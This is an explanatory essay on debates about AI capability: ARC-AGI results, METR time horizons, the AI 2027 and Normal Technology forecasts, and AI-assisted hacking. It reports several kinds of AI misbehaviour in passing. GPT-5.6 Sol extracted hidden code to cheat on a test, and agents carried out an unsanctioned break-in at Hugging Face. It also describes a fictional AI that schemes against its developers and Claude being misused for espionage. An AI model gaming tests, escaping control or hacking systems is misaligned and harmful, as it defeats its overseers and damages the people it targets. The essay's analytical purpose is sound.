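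Voting is so effective because the error rate falls exponentially as the required lead grows. Suppose a single vote is right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with each other. The odds that a wrong move is the first to get k votes ahead are then 1 to 99^k, so increasing the required lead by one vote cuts the error rate by a factor of about a hundred. The chance of getting through all 20 disks is about 34% with a required lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four.

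Voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time, and most jobs cannot be divided into a million identical pieces. One error can also make later errors more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model that has detected a wrong digit in its own output may continue as if the task were to produce wrong digits. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a formula in which the risk of error at step t is q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where q is the initial risk and c is the influence of earlier errors. If both are 1%, the risk at step 100 is 2.7%. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody has fitted the formula to data.

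LeCun's formula therefore works well for a model that writes a long exact answer in one pass without checking it, but it does not set an upper limit on what language models can do. Some of the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are far too long to have come from a system with an uncorrected error rate anywhere near 1%.

### Chollet's test of novelty

Chollet, the engineer who wrote the Keras software library, raised a different objection. He argued that a network trained on text answers by retrieving and blending a huge number of stored patterns, and that it can't work out a procedure unlike any it has seen. Larger models would then score better on familiar material without becoming more intelligent, because Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills.

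He published a test of this in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, such as every enclosed space turning yellow. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, but each has its own rule and the final test uses hidden tasks, so memorised answers are of little use.

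For five years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0%, and in 2024 GPT-4o, though much better at conversation, scored about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it could use about 172 times as much computing power on each task. OpenAI had trained the tested version partly on the test's public practice tasks, and the version it sold the following spring scored 53% on a medium setting. Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough, but not general intelligence, because o3 failed some tasks that people find very easy.

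The episode was also awkward for enthusiasts. The scaling hypothesis of 2020 held that progress would come from bigger networks and more data, but these had barely raised the score. The score rose when models were trained to reason at length before answering. Even in March 2026, the newest models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without such reasoning. Chollet's claim therefore holds up well for plain text predictors, though they are no longer what most people mean by a language model.

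ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles in which several rules interact or a symbol's meaning depends on its surroundings. The commercially available version of o3 scored under 3%. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, ran a contest with a grand prize for reaching 85%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part and that the best score was 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a task.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% on the hidden tasks with a system that runs offline. A network of 76 million parameters, smaller than the smallest GPT-2, scored nearly 36% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. A network that size presumably can do little else, so a respectable score on these grid puzzles is weak evidence of general ability.

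### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, and have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported.

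In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the models' poor performance to the harness. The official harness carried forward only the notes a model wrote, while OpenAI's preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condensed it when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

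GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score with each kind of harness. The table's other rows show the scores Faisal reports from December.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

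Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected to OpenAI's use of the higher figure. The objection has some force if the aim is to rank companies, since the standard harness treats all models alike, but it is less convincing if the aim is to measure ability. According to ARC Prize, the other harness only lets the model reuse its own earlier work, and nobody would test a person's skill at a new game by erasing most of their memory after each turn. Even with the standard harness, scores rose from under 1% to 81% in about eight months.

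Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On these games, Astra has met the efficiency requirement.

"Any skill" is a much larger demand. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once the format was public, which would make the games less novel to Astra than to a person seeing them for the first time. Chollet's foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, aimed at inventing new ideas. People who think language models are a route to general intelligence can call this moving the goalposts, and the foundation acknowledges that it writes new tests as models catch up. But models are catching up faster. They took about five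 years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3.

### The four-year-old's eyes

LeCun's other well-known argument is about data. Large models learn from roughly 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which a person reading day and night would need more than 100,000 years to get through. LeCun compares this with what a child of four has taken in by eye. With about three bytes to a token, 16,000 waking hours, and two million optic nerve fibres that each carry about one byte a second, the sums are:

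Text: 30 × 10^12 tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10^14 bytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

The two totals are about the same. The lower figure of 20 trillion tokens gives 0.6 × 10^14 bytes of text. LeCun infers that nearly all the text humanity has put online holds no more data than a small child has seen, and that a system limited to text will never reach human-level intelligence.

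The estimate is rough. In early 2024 LeCun assumed ten bytes a second for each fibre and a smaller body of text, and calculated that the child received about 50 times as much data. A larger problem is that bytes measure how much a channel carries, not how much anyone can learn from it. An hour of looking at a bedroom wall counts as much as an hour in a busy street, while a physics textbook summarises centuries of observation in a few million bytes. LeCun answers that repetition is useful because a learner can only find structure in data that partly repeats itself. That is true, but if structure is what matters, equal byte totals show nothing. People born blind also grow up to reason well without visual data.

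The comparison shows how differently children and models learn. A four-year-old speaks fluently after hearing tens of millions of words, while language models need many thousands of times that number. This supports Chollet's point about efficiency better than LeCun's point about text.

LeCun has stronger evidence in what machines still can't do. In a speech in Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that no robot can do a new task without training and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in hours, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He grants that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but says the physical world is much harder to predict. The teenager has about sixteen years of experience before the first lesson, but LeCun would say that language models lack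 this experience.

### World models at AMI Labs

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. He left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs, so he has a commercial interest in that claim. In June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for the company (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*).

A world model, in LeCun's sense, is a network that takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the resulting state. Predicting every pixel of a video would be hopeless, since nobody can say how each leaf on a tree will move, so LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts summaries of the video instead. One network, the encoder, turns each stretch of video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network, the predictor, takes the summary of one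 part and predicts the summary of another, such as the next few seconds. Training reduces the gap between the predicted summary and the real one, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details.

If the encoder gave every video the same summary, the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless, so researchers add safeguards to the training that keep the summaries different from one another.

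To act, such a system predicts where several possible sequences of actions would lead and carries out the one that would end closest to a goal. LeCun's colleagues at Meta tried this in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2, which they trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The model could control robot arms to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, with success rates that Meta put at 65% to 80%. This is promising for so little robot data, but it is still far from clearing a kitchen, and no world model yet matches language models at the work people now pay to use them for.

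The two approaches are also less distinct than LeCun suggests. Small language models trained on Othello moves formed an internal representation of the board, and Astra wrote itself rules that predicted what each action in a game would do. Those worlds are small and orderly, and it is not yet clear whether the same methods extend to physical settings such as a kitchen or a road. LeCun could well be right that they don't.

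Yann LeCun doubts that language models will become general intelligence, and he is unusually calm about the dangers of AI. In a *Fortune* interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed that year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes. He expects his own systems to be controllable because engineers will write their goals and limits into them directly. Steven Byrnes shares LeCun's doubt about language models but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. He most fears a machine that predicts the physical world well and searches for the actions that best achieve a fixed goal, because engineers would have to state that goal without a mistake.

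## The growing length of tasks, read in two ways

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives language models software tasks and rates the models by how long the tasks they can complete take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best model could complete about half of the tasks that take an hour. By November 2026 that task length had risen to as much as 27 hours for the best public models. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect this trend to lead soon to AI systems that do AI research by themselves and may escape human control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that the models are improving but expect society to absorb them over decades, as it did electricity.

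### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking out a shell script from a list of four files takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast takes eight hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded.

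Each model then attempts each task about eight times, with tools, and software scores the attempts. The researchers count each one as a success or a failure and fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and the researchers fit h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

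The fall is gradual. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 27-hour horizon has these chances:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 99% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 36% |
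| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The first and last rows rely on extending the curve beyond the range METR can measure well. The middle rows show that a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, which completes half of the tasks that take a person that long, still fails one in five tasks that take less than a day.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the time a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average, so a model's chance of success can vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

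METR also does not count many small tasks as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the million-move Tower of Hanoi that researchers solved by taking a vote on each move was a very short task repeated many times. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

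### From one hour to 27 hours

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes. METR later raised the estimate to an hour using a larger set of 228 tasks, which it describes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Most of the estimates below come from that set, but the first comes from the original study and the last from new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced those tasks in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

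| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. With the larger set, METR estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The table implies slower growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Going from that model's one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, which over 21 months is one every 4.4 months. But the early and late figures come from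 different tasks, so neither estimate is very reliable.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range was this wide because there were too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. The larger set had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is why it needed new tasks.

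Models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one task. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

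A doubling of the horizon also does not mean that ability has doubled. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for models as 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to five hours. That makes some of the progress between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 less impressive than it looked, but not the progress since, because difficulty rises fairly steadily above half an hour. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another. The horizon does have a natural unit, hours of human work, but a doubling refers only to the number of those hours.

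### Ten months to a month of work

Forecasters often ask when models will reach a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. From 27 hours, the sum is short:

log2(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

2.6 doublings × 3.6 months ≈ 9.5 months

That would be about September 2027. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues had projected a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The calculation assumes that the starting figure is right, that the doubling continues at its recent pace, and that a 50% success rate is good enough. It also assumes that the people being timed are the right basis for comparison. METR's testers are skilled but new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, so a task that counts as 27 hours might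 take one of the maintainers only a few.

Changing one assumption at a time gives an idea of how much each matters.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months from November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November figures | 2.6 | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| Doubling slows to 207 days | 2.6 | 18 | May 2028 |
| 80% success, with a horizon five times shorter | 5.0 | 18 | May 2028 |
| Insiders' times, ten times shorter | 6.0 | 21 | September 2028 |
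| 80% success and insiders' times | 8.3 | 30 | May 2029 |

Even a large error in the measured task length moves the forecast date by only a year or two, as long as the doubling continues. A more damaging possibility is that a month of work differs from METR's tasks in kind, not only in length. Those tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are mostly scored automatically, whereas real projects involve other people, changing aims and results that can't be scored that way.

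Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and models did worse on the messier ones. In 2025 no model had a success rate above 30% on the messiest half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* uses this figure to argue that we can learn little about real jobs from the chart. But success rose at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which complicates that objection. A related worry is that developers train models hardest on work a machine can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, mostly tests of programming and mathematics.

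### Automated research in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose coding agents make its research on better training methods 50% faster by early 2026. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which can do any programming job in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, but progress on methods speeds up only about fourfold because the copies share a limited supply of chips and are still poor at choosing which experiments to run.

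The next model has that judgement too. By the autumn it outperforms people at AI research as a whole, and methods improve about 50 times as fast as they would with people alone. Superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

OpenBrain trains these systems to succeed at tasks and to appear honest, and the automated researcher develops its own goals. It begins shaping its successor to serve those goals, and the staff find evidence of this. In one ending, the company continues because it fears losing to China, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can monitor, which leaves a small committee in control of a superintelligence. The second ending is happier, but the committee could obviously misuse that control.

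A rising time horizon supports the first half of this story, in which AI becomes able to do the research. It does not support the second half, because METR's curve would look the same even if every model on it were perfectly obedient.

The authors have moved their forecast dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo already thought 2028 a better guess than 2027 when the scenario came out, and by late 2025 he favoured about 2030. In August 2026 he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said they now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

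The biggest reason for the change was a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to imply that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Under their own model, which was less than three months old, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Such a large change after one report may mean that the forecasters responded properly to surprising evidence, that their forecast was never very firm, or both.

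### Slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI and that its effects will come gradually. They still consider AI important, comparing it with electricity and the internet.

They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product that does a particular job reliably. Diffusion, usually the slowest of the three, happens as organisations adopt the product and rearrange their work to benefit from it. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came once they had rebuilt factories around many small motors and retrained the workers, which took about 40 years.

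People have good reason to adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Many American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside study later found that it missed two-thirds of the cases. On this view, a rising time horizon describes invention and some innovation, but it doesn't show when a hospital will trust an agent with a month of work.

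The essay also separates intelligence from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but are much more powerful because they have better technology. AI is part of that technology, and an AI system gets power of its own only if someone gives it accounts, money or machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore limit what AI systems can access, monitor them and keep people in charge of important decisions. They also doubt that more intelligence would help much in some fields. Elections, for example, may be so unpredictable that no system could forecast them much better than trained people.

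This is a useful correction to stories in which a program takes over just by being clever. But companies already give agents passwords and permission to run code, because agents need that access to save labour. If businesses that withhold it lose money to those that grant it, more capable AI will tend to gain power through ordinary commerce, even if it never schemes to do so.

On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where attacks reach their targets. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud, since the text may be identical. Mail filters, browsers and banks have more of the context and can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the email. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before criminals do. This approach doesn't depend on keeping models secret, which is an advantage when capable open-weight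 models are a few months behind the best closed ones.

Relying on defences outside the model works best when an attack is small and the target can recover, as when a bank can refund a customer. Biological weapons are harder to handle this way because nobody can recall a virus. The best outside defences against them include checks by suppliers and stocks of vaccines, which a government may need years to improve. In such cases it seems sensible to keep the safeguards inside the model as well, even if they are imperfect.

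### The critics, and one exception

Alexander and others from the *AI 2027* team replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI was already spreading faster than the essay predicted, because doctors, lawyers and officials had begun to use chatbots at work without waiting for an approved product. Their more important argument was that AI companies can use their own models for research without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to approve them. If AI speeds up that research, capabilities could rise steeply before most of the economy has adopted earlier models.

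The two camps later found they agreed on more than their readers supposed. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers from both sides accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about how likely that was.

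In July 2026 Narayanan said the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks it. He and Kapoor also expect models to keep improving quickly, as they wrote with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, so benchmark scores alone can hardly refute their position. A time horizon of a month, or even a year, would be compatible with it.

The claim that turning a capability into a useful product is slow would be weaker if agents handled real work about as well as they handle METR's tasks. If AI research became self-reinforcing, Narayanan's own exception would apply.

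### Models at real work

METR ran one of the best-known tests of how AI affects the speed of real work. In the first half of 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether the programmers could use AI tools on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

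The models of that time had horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks, but a good score there did not guarantee that they would help experts working in their own code. Missing context probably explains much of this. The programmers knew things about their projects that the AI tools did not, and they spent time checking and correcting what the tools wrote.

In February 2026, METR updated this result with a larger trial that had started the previous August. Programmers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect. The trial also had a new flaw, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed some of the jobs where AI helped most. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding programmers up by then, but that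 its data could not show by how much.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working on the company's own research completed without help 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so the staff evidently find the agents worth using even though they often fail.

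If agents succeed at slightly under half of the tasks in that range, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's work is probably around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a far bigger gap at 80% success. The horizon it uses for the best models of September, 26.7 hours, is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

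The comparison exaggerates the gap with METR's own measurements. Naam's 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a general index of benchmark scores, and METR's measured 27 hours is for 50% success, so METR's figure for 80% is presumably nearer five. Also, nobody could complete some real assignments as described. If a fifth of the tasks were like that, no model could reach 80% success at any length, so even a very good model would have an 80% horizon of zero. Naam discusses this objection too.

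Still, a tenfold gap at 50% success is large, and Naam is right that people who quote METR's hours as hours of ordinary work are mistaken. Some of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. If insiders work 5 to 18 times faster than METR's testers, 27 hours becomes 1.5 to 5.4 hours, within the range OpenAI reports.

If success on OpenAI's tasks falls with length as steeply as it does on METR's, the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months, close to METR's 3.6 months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. On this evidence, METR's chart greatly overstates how much ordinary research a model can take over, but its slope may be roughly right.

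Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand against that standard, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

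The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so having a model check its own report would not have fixed much. The models could average 82% without producing one acceptable piece of work because a report can get most things right and still need someone to redo the part that matters. This favours Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why a capable model is not yet a useful employee.

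Results from METR's newest tasks support the same conclusion. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so the failure also matters for *AI 2027*, where the automated researcher has to know which questions are worth asking.

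### Whether AI research has begun to feed on itself

The evidence that moved Kokotajlo and his colleagues came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on unusually deep access to Anthropic's data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the increase was due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

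Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the finding that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company had told investors it might soon meet. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, an estimate that depends mostly on that condition.

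Whether AI's speed-up of AI research compounds depends on how long each round of improvement takes compared with the one before. Suppose that AI research takes six months to make models twice as productive at AI research, and that each later doubling takes 70% as long as the last. Any number of doublings would then fit within 6 / (1 − 0.7) = 20 months, so progress would explode until it reached some physical limit. If each doubling instead takes 110% as long as the last, because good ideas get harder to find or chips run short, the models keep improving but there is no explosion. A twofold speed-up today is consistent with both cases, so it can't be used to predict which will happen.

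Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into steps: better models supply more research labour, the labour must raise the total research effort, and the effort must produce better models. After reading the report, Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than expected, so full automation of AI research is closer. Davidson's view of the second step changed only a little. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that scarce computing power would block such gains from the start, but the shortage could still limit them later, when there are far more automated researchers than chips for their experiments.

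Narayanan's exception has therefore not clearly come true, but it is no longer a remote possibility. If it did come true, he and Kapoor might still be right that hospitals and factories would take time to change. Their policy on misuse would be more likely to fail, because defences at the point of attack need time to adapt to each new model. A company that used its models to speed up its own research could produce several generations of them before its customers had finished preparing for one.

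## Claude Mythos and AI-assisted hacking

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Five months later the company held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. By autumn 2026 the British government's cybersecurity agency was reporting a rise in AI-assisted attacks. People directed these attacks, unlike the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out with no human attacker behind them.

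### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September of that year. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, within a framework they had built to assign tasks to several copies at once.

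People picked the targets and deceived Claude by claiming to be a security firm testing defences. Claude then surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. According to Anthropic, it stopped for an operator's approval perhaps four to six times in each campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

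Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the hacking campaign, but that estimate excludes the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He thought the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

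On this account, Claude let a few skilled people do the work of many. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to run such attacks too. That may be true, but this case is weak evidence for it because the attackers were well funded and experienced. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

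### Doubts about the account

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check for the same intruders. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Beaumont also objected that the intruders' methods were all off the shelf and already detectable. Anthropic largely agrees about the tools, most of which were free security software.

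Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary software could have done. Klein's estimate of ten people only partly answers this question about marginal risk.

In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security executive Dan Tentler refused to believe that the attackers could make the model do things nobody else could. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese spies would choose an American model whose maker could watch them, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Anthropic published little of its evidence that the group was Chinese. Klein said that the hackers kept office hours and took weekends off, but that he could not disclose everything.

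The day after publishing, Anthropic corrected its claim about the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error was large for a document meant to show how far the attack exceeded human speed, though several requests per second is still too fast for a person. The critics gave no strong reason to think the campaign had not happened, but they did show that people outside Anthropic could say little about how well the attackers would have done without Claude.

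### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public, much as OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had equally capable models.

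Hacking into a system usually requires finding a flaw in the software and building an exploit, a working means of taking advantage of the flaw. Mythos Preview could do both. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, put the cost of that search at under $20,000 for a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. The model found another flaw, 16 years old, in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues thought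 an attacker would struggle to make much use of it.

The biggest change was in building exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call this one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. The table compares Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model a month earlier. The last two rows come from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body.

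| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Up-to-date programs fully taken over | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated attacks completed, out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

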